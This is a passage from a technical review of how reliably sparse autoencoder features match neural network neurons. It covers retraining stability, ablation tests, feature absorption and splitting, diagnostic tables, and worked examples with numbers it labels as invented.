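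They measure how similarly two features with activations $f$ and $g$ fire by

$$\rho = \frac{\mathbb{E}[fg]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[f^2]\,\mathbb{E}[g^2]}},$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over inputs. If the rest of the model is linear, the similarity between the effects of removing the two features equals $\rho$ times the cosine similarity between their decoder directions after the rest of the model has transformed them. Features that rarely fire together therefore can't have similar effects overall, however alike their directions are. Perpendicular directions can have the same effect if later layers turn them into the same output.

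Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, measured the effects directly in two image models, DINOv2 and SigLIP. He removed a feature from one autoencoder's layer, separately removed its Hungarian match from another run, and compared the resulting changes in the model's output. If these changes are $\delta$ and $\delta'$, the output error is

$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum \lVert \delta' - \delta \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert \delta \rVert^2},$$

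with both sums over the same set of images. A pair passes if $\epsilon$ is at most 0.25, which means that the difference between the two changes is at most half the size of the first. A match that changes the output in the right direction but only half as much has an error of exactly 0.25 and just passes.

Li trained five autoencoders for each of three settings and tested 2,560 pairs per setting. A pair counted as a strong match if its encoder and decoder similarities were both above 0.7.

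| Setting | Pairs that pass | Strong matches that pass |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 12% | 304 of 512 |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 41% | 1,057 of 1,338 |
| DINOv2, layer 11, half as many features | 70% | 1,790 of 2,016 |

No weaker match passed. No match passed in a dictionary with random decoder directions either, and no pair passed when Li shuffled the matches among trained features. This test separates trained dictionaries from random ones much more clearly than label scores did. The shares depend somewhat on the bound. At layer 6 of DINOv2, they range from 7.5% with a bound of 0.1 to 16.3% with a bound of 0.5.

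A similarity threshold of 0.7 was thus too lenient. Li could predict most outcomes from the decoder and encoder similarities, but the rule that worked best on a separate development setting required at least 0.96 for the decoder and 0.71 for the encoder. That rule was wrong for 57 to 86 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting.

A comparison at the autoencoder's own layer did better. The error there, with each feature's contribution in place of its effect on the output, is

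$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho.$$

In this formula, $c$ is the decoder similarity, $\rho$ is the activation similarity defined above, and $r$ compares the overall strength of the match's activations with that of the first feature's. If the match has the same direction and fires at the same strength, but on only half of the relevant image patches, then $c = 1$ and both $\rho$ and $r$ are about 0.71, so the error is 0.5 and the rule predicts failure. With a bound of 0.25, this rule was wrong for only 23 to 34 pairs per setting.

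Li added the rule after seeing the main results, but the rule kept its advantage on new images and on a second sample of features. It doesn't entirely replace the output test. One pair had an error of 0.18 at the layer and 0.45 at the output, and the disagreement persisted on images that weren't used to select the pair.

These results are for image models, and Li compared whole features rather than neuron sets. To compare neuron sets the same way, one could subtract each feature only from its assigned neurons and compute the output error between the two runs.

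### Artefact or different division

Researchers disagree about what it means when a feature does not return. Shabalin and Piotrowski suspect that features without a matching neuron are somewhat arbitrary, which would make a missing feature an artefact of its random start. *PhysSAE* (2026), a study of networks trained to solve physics equations, takes the view that the model represents something in the same region of its activations as the missing feature, but each run divides that region into features differently. It interprets an average similarity of about 0.35 between paired features as a sign of different but equally valid decompositions.

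Three neurons are enough to show how this can happen. Suppose the first run learns one feature per neuron, with decoder directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), while the second learns

$$\left(\tfrac23, \tfrac23, -\tfrac13\right),\quad \left(\tfrac23, -\tfrac13, \tfrac23\right),\quad \left(-\tfrac13, \tfrac23, \tfrac23\right).$$

No similarity between the runs exceeds 0.67, so every feature counts as missing, even though both sets of directions span the same three-dimensional space. After retraining, we can still say that these three neurons together carry these three features, but not which neuron belongs to which feature.

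Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of this on a larger scale. Features that returned in at most 5% of runs occupied a space with fewer effective dimensions than the stable features did, and that space was similar from run to run. In artificial data where several underlying features were confined to a few dimensions, autoencoders also recovered the space the features shared but not the individual features.

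The GPT-2 result is less specific than the three-neuron example. The unstable features occupied a space whose number of effective dimensions was about 60% of the residual stream's size. A random direction would have about 60% of its squared length in a space that large, so finding a missing feature mostly inside it is weak evidence that the second run recovered that feature in another form.

The unstable features also mattered less to the model. They fired less than half as often as stable ones, so Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many of them to compensate. Even so, removing them harmed reconstruction and next-token prediction much less than removing stable features did. Labels mentioned substrings for 38.9% of unstable features and 11.3% of stable ones. But the effects of removal were averaged over ordinary text, and an unstable feature for a rare subject could be important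 when that subject comes up.

Li tested whether several features in the second run could together replace a missing one. He selected up to eight features one at a time and, in a separate test, fitted a weighted sum of all the second run's contributions. Among weaker matches, the weighted sum passed for at most 11 pairs in any setting. This is evidence against the second run having split the feature into parts, since adding the parts would restore it, but it is weaker evidence against the run having divided the same space differently. In the three-neuron example, each second-run feature carries parts of all three originals, so no fixed weighting of their contributions removes just one. Removing all three features in each run and comparing the effects would be a fairer test.

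A dictionary may also be too small to hold every real feature, so each run learns a different selection. Paulo and Belrose suggest that a single run probably misses many interpretable features, such as the one for Supreme Court citations. But lack of room is probably not the main problem. If it were, the share of features that return should rise as the dictionary grows, and in the TopK transcoders it fell from about 30% to 2%.

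One-to-one pairing also hides partial matches. Suvorikova and colleagues use optimal transport, which lets a feature have several partners. They weight each feature by its share of its dictionary's total squared activation, then distribute that weight among the other dictionary's features, mostly to those that fire on the same inputs. In one pair of autoencoders for a tiny language model, two features both responded to "mom", "dad" and "my". Almost 99% of the first feature's weight went to the second, but this made up only 55% of the second's weight, so the second apparently covers more than the first. The method can describe splitting and absorption in the same way, though Suvorikova and colleagues caution that such a match does not prove that two features have the same meaning or the same effect on the model.

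### Errors that return

Gerasimov and colleagues built more stable dictionaries by pooling features from many runs, removing near-duplicates and keeping the ones that recurred most often. After brief further training, these dictionaries reconstructed the activations almost as well as ordinary ones. Selecting features this way removes those that depend on a particular run's starting weights, but it keeps any errors that recur in every run.

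Absorption is one such mistake, because it lowers the loss whatever the seed. In the earlier four-neuron example, two runs can both learn the same absorbed "short" feature, with a similarity of 1 and the same two wrong neurons in its neuron set. The pair would also pass Li's output test, because the two features have the same effect. Mixing caused by too low an L0 can also reappear after retraining.

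A stable feature need not be interpretable either, as the rarely active cluster in Neel Nanda's replication showed.

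## Working out what a failed check means

A single failed check is rarely enough to identify the error. If removing a learned feature leaves the model's output unchanged, the feature may be spurious, the model may have other features for the same concept, or it may use this feature for an output that the researcher did not measure. A passed check can be just as ambiguous, since a feature that mixes several concepts can reappear every time the autoencoder is retrained. Researchers have to compare the results of several checks to tell the errors apart.

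### Expected results for each kind of error

In this table, P marks a pattern that researchers have reported, and I marks one inferred from how the error works.

| Case | New inputs | Intervention | Null comparison | Retraining | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound feature | Fires on the concept, rarely on near misses (P) | Removal affects the expected outputs more than controls do (P), unless other features compensate (I) | Beats null features if the test is hard enough (I) | Usually returns with similar neurons (I) | Keep it and report the checks |
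| Spurious feature | Can still get a good label score (P) | No more effect than controls (I) | No better than null features (I) | Usually does not return (I) | Try harder tests, then report as unverified |
| Mixed feature | Fires on unrelated kinds of input (I) | Different neurons matter for each kind of input (I) | Can beat null features (I) | Can return (I) | Separate the parts |
| Split feature | Detection improves when related features are added (P) | Removing the group has more effect than removing one part (I) | Each part can beat null features (I) | The parts may differ between runs (I) | Group the parts |
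| Absorption | Misses particular cases that a classifier recognises (P) | In those cases, removing a more specific feature removes the general concept (P) | Can beat null features (I) | Likely to return (I) | Include the more specific feature |
| Wrong concept label | Fires consistently, but not on what the label describes (P) | Affects outputs unrelated to the label (I) | Result improves with a better label (I) | Returns as often as a sound feature (I) | Relabel and test again |
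| Wrongly cut neuron set | The feature passes, but its neurons predict it poorly (P) | Subtracting the feature from its set alone has too little effect (I) | The feature beats its null, but the set may not (I) | The full decoder direction returns (I) | Choose the neurons again |

Absorption has the most distinctive pattern. To detect it, Chanin and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the model's activations and looked for words that were classified correctly but did not activate the feature. They then ablated the other active features to find which one carried the missing information.

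It is less clear how common absorption is in autoencoders for MLP blocks. Paulo and Belrose found none in theirs, but thought the existing test might not suit those autoencoders. Shabalin and Piotrowski report that their transcoders do not show absorption by default.

The results of interventions are harder to interpret. Barez and colleagues suggest that a feature contains other concepts if its effects do not match its label. But it could equally be a feature that represents a single concept and has the wrong label. To check this, one can test whether a single new label fits all its activations.

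The order of the checks matters too. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a visual tool for diagnosing large numbers of features, which three experts tried on a dictionary of 16,384. The user first compares pairs of similar features, looking for a concept that the autoencoder has divided without a clear boundary. This comes first because each part of a divided concept can look good by itself. For the remaining features, the user compares labels from three language-model methods with the text that activates the feature. If the labels don't fit, the user finally decides whether the text has a pattern that the labels don't describe or no pattern at all.

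This procedure doesn't use interventions or neuron sets. It also has no category for mixed features, so a feature that responds to two unrelated subjects could be grouped with spurious features as having no coherent pattern.

### Example: a feature for legal text and recipes

The numbers in this example are invented. A learned feature has an encoder weight of 0.5 on each of six neurons and a bias (the constant added to its response) of −1. Legal text activates neurons 1 to 3 at strength 1, and recipes activate neurons 4 to 6 at strength 1. If the constant vector $b_d$ is zero, the feature's activation is the same for both:

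$$3 \times 0.5 \times 1 - 1 = 0.5.$$

The decoder direction has the same weight on all six neurons, about 0.41. The neurons also all have the same correlation with the feature, which is 0.70 if 1% of tokens are legal text and another 1% are recipes. All the usual ways of choosing a neuron set would therefore return the same six neurons.

The problem is visible in the neurons' activity on individual inputs. On legal text, the feature adds about 0.2 to the reconstruction of all six neurons, including neurons 4 to 6, which are inactive. On recipes, neurons 1 to 3 are inactive instead. The six neurons are therefore never all active at once, even though the decoder assigns them to one feature.

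Silent neurons are not proof of an error. The feature might represent something that legal text and recipes share, such as numbered instructions, with different neurons carrying it in each kind of text. To find out, one can switch off each half of the set separately and measure how much worse the model's predictions become:

| Neurons switched off | Increase in loss on legal text | Increase in loss on recipes |
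|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 4 to 6 | 0 | 0.35 |
| Three random neurons | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The zeros were certain because switching off a silent neuron changes nothing. The two large increases show that the model's predictions depend on each half, and the particular predictions that get worse help identify what the feature represents. If switching off neurons 1 to 3 harms predictions of legal terms and switching off neurons 4 to 6 harms predictions of ingredients, the feature is mixed. If switching off either group harms predictions of the next number in a list, "numbered instructions" is a better explanation.

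Subtracting the whole feature would have been less informative, because it would have affected both kinds of text and pushed the silent neurons to about −0.2, a value ReLU neurons never produce.

A unit that responds to two concepts might represent how they combine. Claflin's *Feature Integration Spaces* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that responds to both "late" and "party" because it computes something about their relationship, such as "fashionable". To look for such units, Claflin trained another network to predict an autoencoder's reconstruction error from combinations of its features. He tested units derived from this network on text that was formal or informal and emotional or neutral, in all four combinations. Changing one unit's activation altered the model's scores for formal and emotional words in a way that was not just the sum of two separate effects (p = 0.027).

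This is weak evidence, because Claflin chose the unit from 7,500 for being the most sensitive to the four kinds of text. The part of the network that models nonlinear combinations also supplied only 4.5% of the correction to the reconstruction.

The four-way comparison is still useful, provided it measures the model's output. In the invented example, a court ruling about a recipe would activate all six neurons, giving the feature an activation of $6 \times 0.5 - 1 = 2$. That is twice the sum of its activations on the two subjects alone, but the excess comes entirely from the bias. A better test would use the same kind of text, switch off the two halves separately and together, and compare the effects on the model's predictions.

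### Example: a feature that fails three checks

The numbers here are invented too. A feature labelled "expressions of regret" has a label score of 0.88, but null features chosen in the same way also score 0.88. Removing the labelled feature raises the model's loss on text expressing regret by 0.002, the same as removing a matched control. After five retrainings, the feature's best match has a cosine similarity of only 0.3.

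Each result could have an innocent explanation:

- The null features may score well because the test is easy. Expressions of regret contain words such as "sorry", which even a poor feature could detect.
- Removal may have no effect because other features compensate, or because the model uses the feature for a different output.
- The feature may be missing from the other runs because they divided the same activations differently. In the experiment by Paulo and Belrose, a feature for definite articles in legal and other formal documents had a label score of 0.91, but its counterpart in another run had a similarity of only 0.27 and responded to punctuation and short connecting words.

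The combination is more convincing because a sound feature would have to fail for several different reasons. Suppose 30% of features are spurious, and a spurious feature fails each check 90% of the time. A feature that is not spurious ties with null features 50% of the time, and fails each of the other two checks 30% of the time. The probability that the feature is spurious is then:

| Failed checks | Probability that the feature is spurious |
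|---|---|
| Null comparison only | 44% |
| Intervention only | 56% |
| Retraining only | 56% |
| All three | 87% |

The single-check rows assume the other two results are unknown. The last row assumes the failures are independent once we know whether the feature is spurious, which is probably too optimistic. A small part of a split feature could fail all three checks for related reasons. Its label may be easy to predict, the other parts may compensate when it is removed, and another run may divide the concept differently. If a tenth of the non-spurious features are parts of this kind and always fail all three checks, the probability that a feature failing all three is spurious falls from 87% to 69%.

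The next step is therefore to remove the feature along with other features that respond to regret, and compare the effect with that of removing a control group of the same size. A harder label test could include apologies quoted in news reports, sarcastic apologies, and phrases such as "the sorry state of the roads". If removing the group has no effect and the feature still does no better than null features on this test, "spurious" is the best explanation, though the model might still use the feature for an output nobody has tested.

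### Several neurons for "red"

A learned feature can draw on several neurons without being mixed. For example, a prompt asking Gemma 3 4B to translate the Russian word for "red" activates three polysemantic neurons at layer 22. Shabalin and Piotrowski used ablations and a map of influences within the model to show that two of these neurons helped the model predict "red".

In one of their TopK transcoders, the researchers found two features whose strongest examples all contained the token "red". They approximated each feature's decoder direction as a weighted sum of the output directions of four neurons:

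| Neuron | What activates it | Weight in feature 28197 | Weight in feature 29081 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5039 | "red", "transparent" and related words | 0.68 | 0.49 |
| 7405 | Colour words | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| 10102 | Similar-sounding words, such as "red", "ted" and "teddy" | not used | 0.21 |
| 10100 | Word pieces such as "rid", "rig" and "rip" | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| 4137 | The letter R | 0.09 | not used |

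Each neuron reduces the ambiguity of the others. Neuron 5039 alone doesn't show whether the text is about red or transparency, and neuron 7405 alone doesn't show which colour it is about, but "red" fits both. The main neurons here are active together, unlike in the example with legal text and recipes, where the two halves of the neuron set were active on different inputs.

For feature 28197, the combination of four neurons has a cosine similarity of 0.85 to the decoder direction, compared with 0.73 for neuron 5039 alone. For feature 29081, the figures are 0.78 and 0.58. The four neurons therefore account for about 72% of the squared length of the decoder direction for feature 28197 and about 61% for feature 29081.

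A public transcoder for the same model had a feature that matched only neuron 5039, and this feature responded to both "red" and "transparent". The feature with the fewest neurons was the mixed one, so a short list of neurons is not a sign that the assignment is right.

The two features are active at the same time, so they may be overlapping versions of one concept rather than separate parts of it. Shabalin and Piotrowski also do not report whether the same combinations reappear after retraining. A null comparison would help show whether a search for the best four neurons finds equally sensible neurons for a random direction.

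### Remedies and their costs

Relabelling is the easiest remedy. Kim and colleagues distinguish labels that miss a surface pattern from labels that miss a context such as topic or tone, so that a language model can be given more specific instructions for writing a new label. For example, they describe a feature that fires on "freind", "adress" and "recieve". A label about letters to friends would miss that these are all spelling mistakes. The new label needs testing on text that wasn't used to write it.

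You can separate a mixed feature by grouping the inputs that activate it according to which neurons are active, then deriving a neuron set from each group. In the six-neuron example, two features that each kept the original bias and half of the encoder weights would respond only to their own subject. Real groups of neurons usually overlap, so the division is less clear. A meta-SAE, the second autoencoder trained on decoder directions, can also separate mixed features, but it can split sound features too, such as the one for Einstein.

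The remedy for a split feature is to group its parts. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) defines these parts as together covering the broad feature's inputs with almost no overlap, so features that often fire together may be duplicates. A weak feature is a poor starting point for a group, because almost any addition will improve it. *Tree SAE* (2026) counts a feature as representing a first letter only if its F1 score is above 0.4.

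A group of features makes all the false detections of its members. Suppose five features together detect 90% of Arabic tokens, and each fires wrongly on a different 0.1% of other tokens. In ordinary text, only 19% of the group's detections would be correct, compared with 54% for the single feature in the earlier calculation. With absorption, it can be better to add the more specific feature only where the general one does not fire.

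Retraining with a different width or L0 can help when many features in a dictionary have the same problem. In Gemma-2-2B, Chanin and colleagues found that autoencoders with a low L0 tended to have first-letter features with few false detections but many misses, while those with a high L0 tended to have the reverse. No combination of width and L0 removed absorption. Retraining also means labelling features and choosing neurons again. The training itself can take little computation. Shabalin and Piotrowski needed about three hours on one H200 graphics processor for most of their single-layer TopK transcoders.

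Finding a feature again after changing the autoencoder's settings is a harder test than finding it again after changing only the seed. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues varied the width and L0 of their autoencoders for the neutrino model. Every dictionary had a counterpart of the "bright and clean" feature that passed their matched comparisons, with an AUC between 0.84 and 0.99. A concept missing from one layer can also be present in another. They found no feature in the final layer that reliably tracked depth in the detector, but one in layer 2 did, with an AUC of 0.986.

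One can also change the training loss. *C²R* (2026) proposes a penalty against spreading one concept over several learned features. The penalty treats each feature's activations across several inputs as a vector and adds up the vectors' lengths. If one feature fires at strength 1 on two inputs, its vector is (1, 1), with a length of about 1.41. If two features each fire at strength 1 on a different one of those inputs, their vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the lengths add up to 2, so the penalty discourages splitting. But it could also encourage merging unrelated concepts, such as legal text and recipes, into one feature unless the reconstruction error outweighs it.

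Returning to neurons avoids errors in the dictionary, but neurons respond to several things. Clustering partly solves this problem. For 50 neurons in Gemma 3 4B, Shabalin and Piotrowski took the inputs that activate each neuron and used k-means, a standard clustering method, to group them by the activity of the rest of the layer. A language model could tell the resulting clusters apart 93.3% of the time, compared with 93.7% for clusters based on a transcoder's features. But each cluster depends on activity throughout the layer, so it doesn't provide a short list of neurons.

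Barez and colleagues suggest that supervised methods such as linear classifiers may be more reliable than autoencoder features when the concept is known in advance. In the first-letter experiments, no autoencoder feature matched the linear classifiers. However, supervised methods need labelled examples, and a classifier may rely on information the model does not use.

If none of these remedies settles the question, researchers should report the assignment as unverified, along with the checks and their results. This may not satisfy someone who needs a decision, but other researchers can still use the feature as a hypothesis without mistaking its neuron set for an established fact.

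### Must a feature be true, or only useful?

Some researchers think a learned feature should correspond to something in the original model. Shabalin and Piotrowski say that to count as "real", a feature should reappear when the autoencoder is trained with a different seed. They recommend that evaluations focus on features that reappear and match the original layer's computation. By this standard, a clear label is not enough to make a feature real. They are unsure whether the model represents features like the ones for "red".

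Paulo and Belrose draw a different conclusion from so many features failing to return. They regard a dictionary as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations, rather than a complete list of the features the model uses. In their view, researchers are looking for useful ways to divide the activations into categories, which they can then divide further. Two dictionaries could therefore both be good even if they contain different features.

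Barez and colleagues take a position between these two. They advise against calling autoencoder features the true ones, but want researchers to test whether each feature affects the model as its label suggests. They also leave open whether a network has one correct description at all. They worry about relying on usefulness mainly because two networks can produce the same output in different ways. If researchers find no sign of deception in a simplified replacement for a model, the original may still contain a mechanism for it that the replacement lacks.

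How much this matters depends on the purpose. The neutrino researchers used their dictionary to find information that the direction prediction did not use, then trained a new network to use it. When they kept the 20% of events that this network rated most reliable, the median error in direction was 3.2 degrees, compared with 20.2 degrees when they selected events by the best single detector measurement. The new network read the model's original activations rather than the learned features, so the researchers needed the dictionary only as a source of good ideas.

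Showing that particular neurons encode a concept takes more than a useful dictionary, because the claim is about the model, and two equally useful dictionaries can assign the same neuron to different concepts. Tests of whether a dictionary matches the model are also imperfect. Absorbed features can reappear in every run, and comparing features with individual neurons can undervalue features that combine several neurons.

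Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues report numbers from one main dictionary for convenience and do not treat it as the correct set of features. They draw conclusions about the model only from patterns that recur across dictionaries. A counterpart of their "bright and clean" feature appeared in all four training runs and met every validation criterion in three. The feature for noisy events met the criteria in only one run, although the other runs had features with a similar response.
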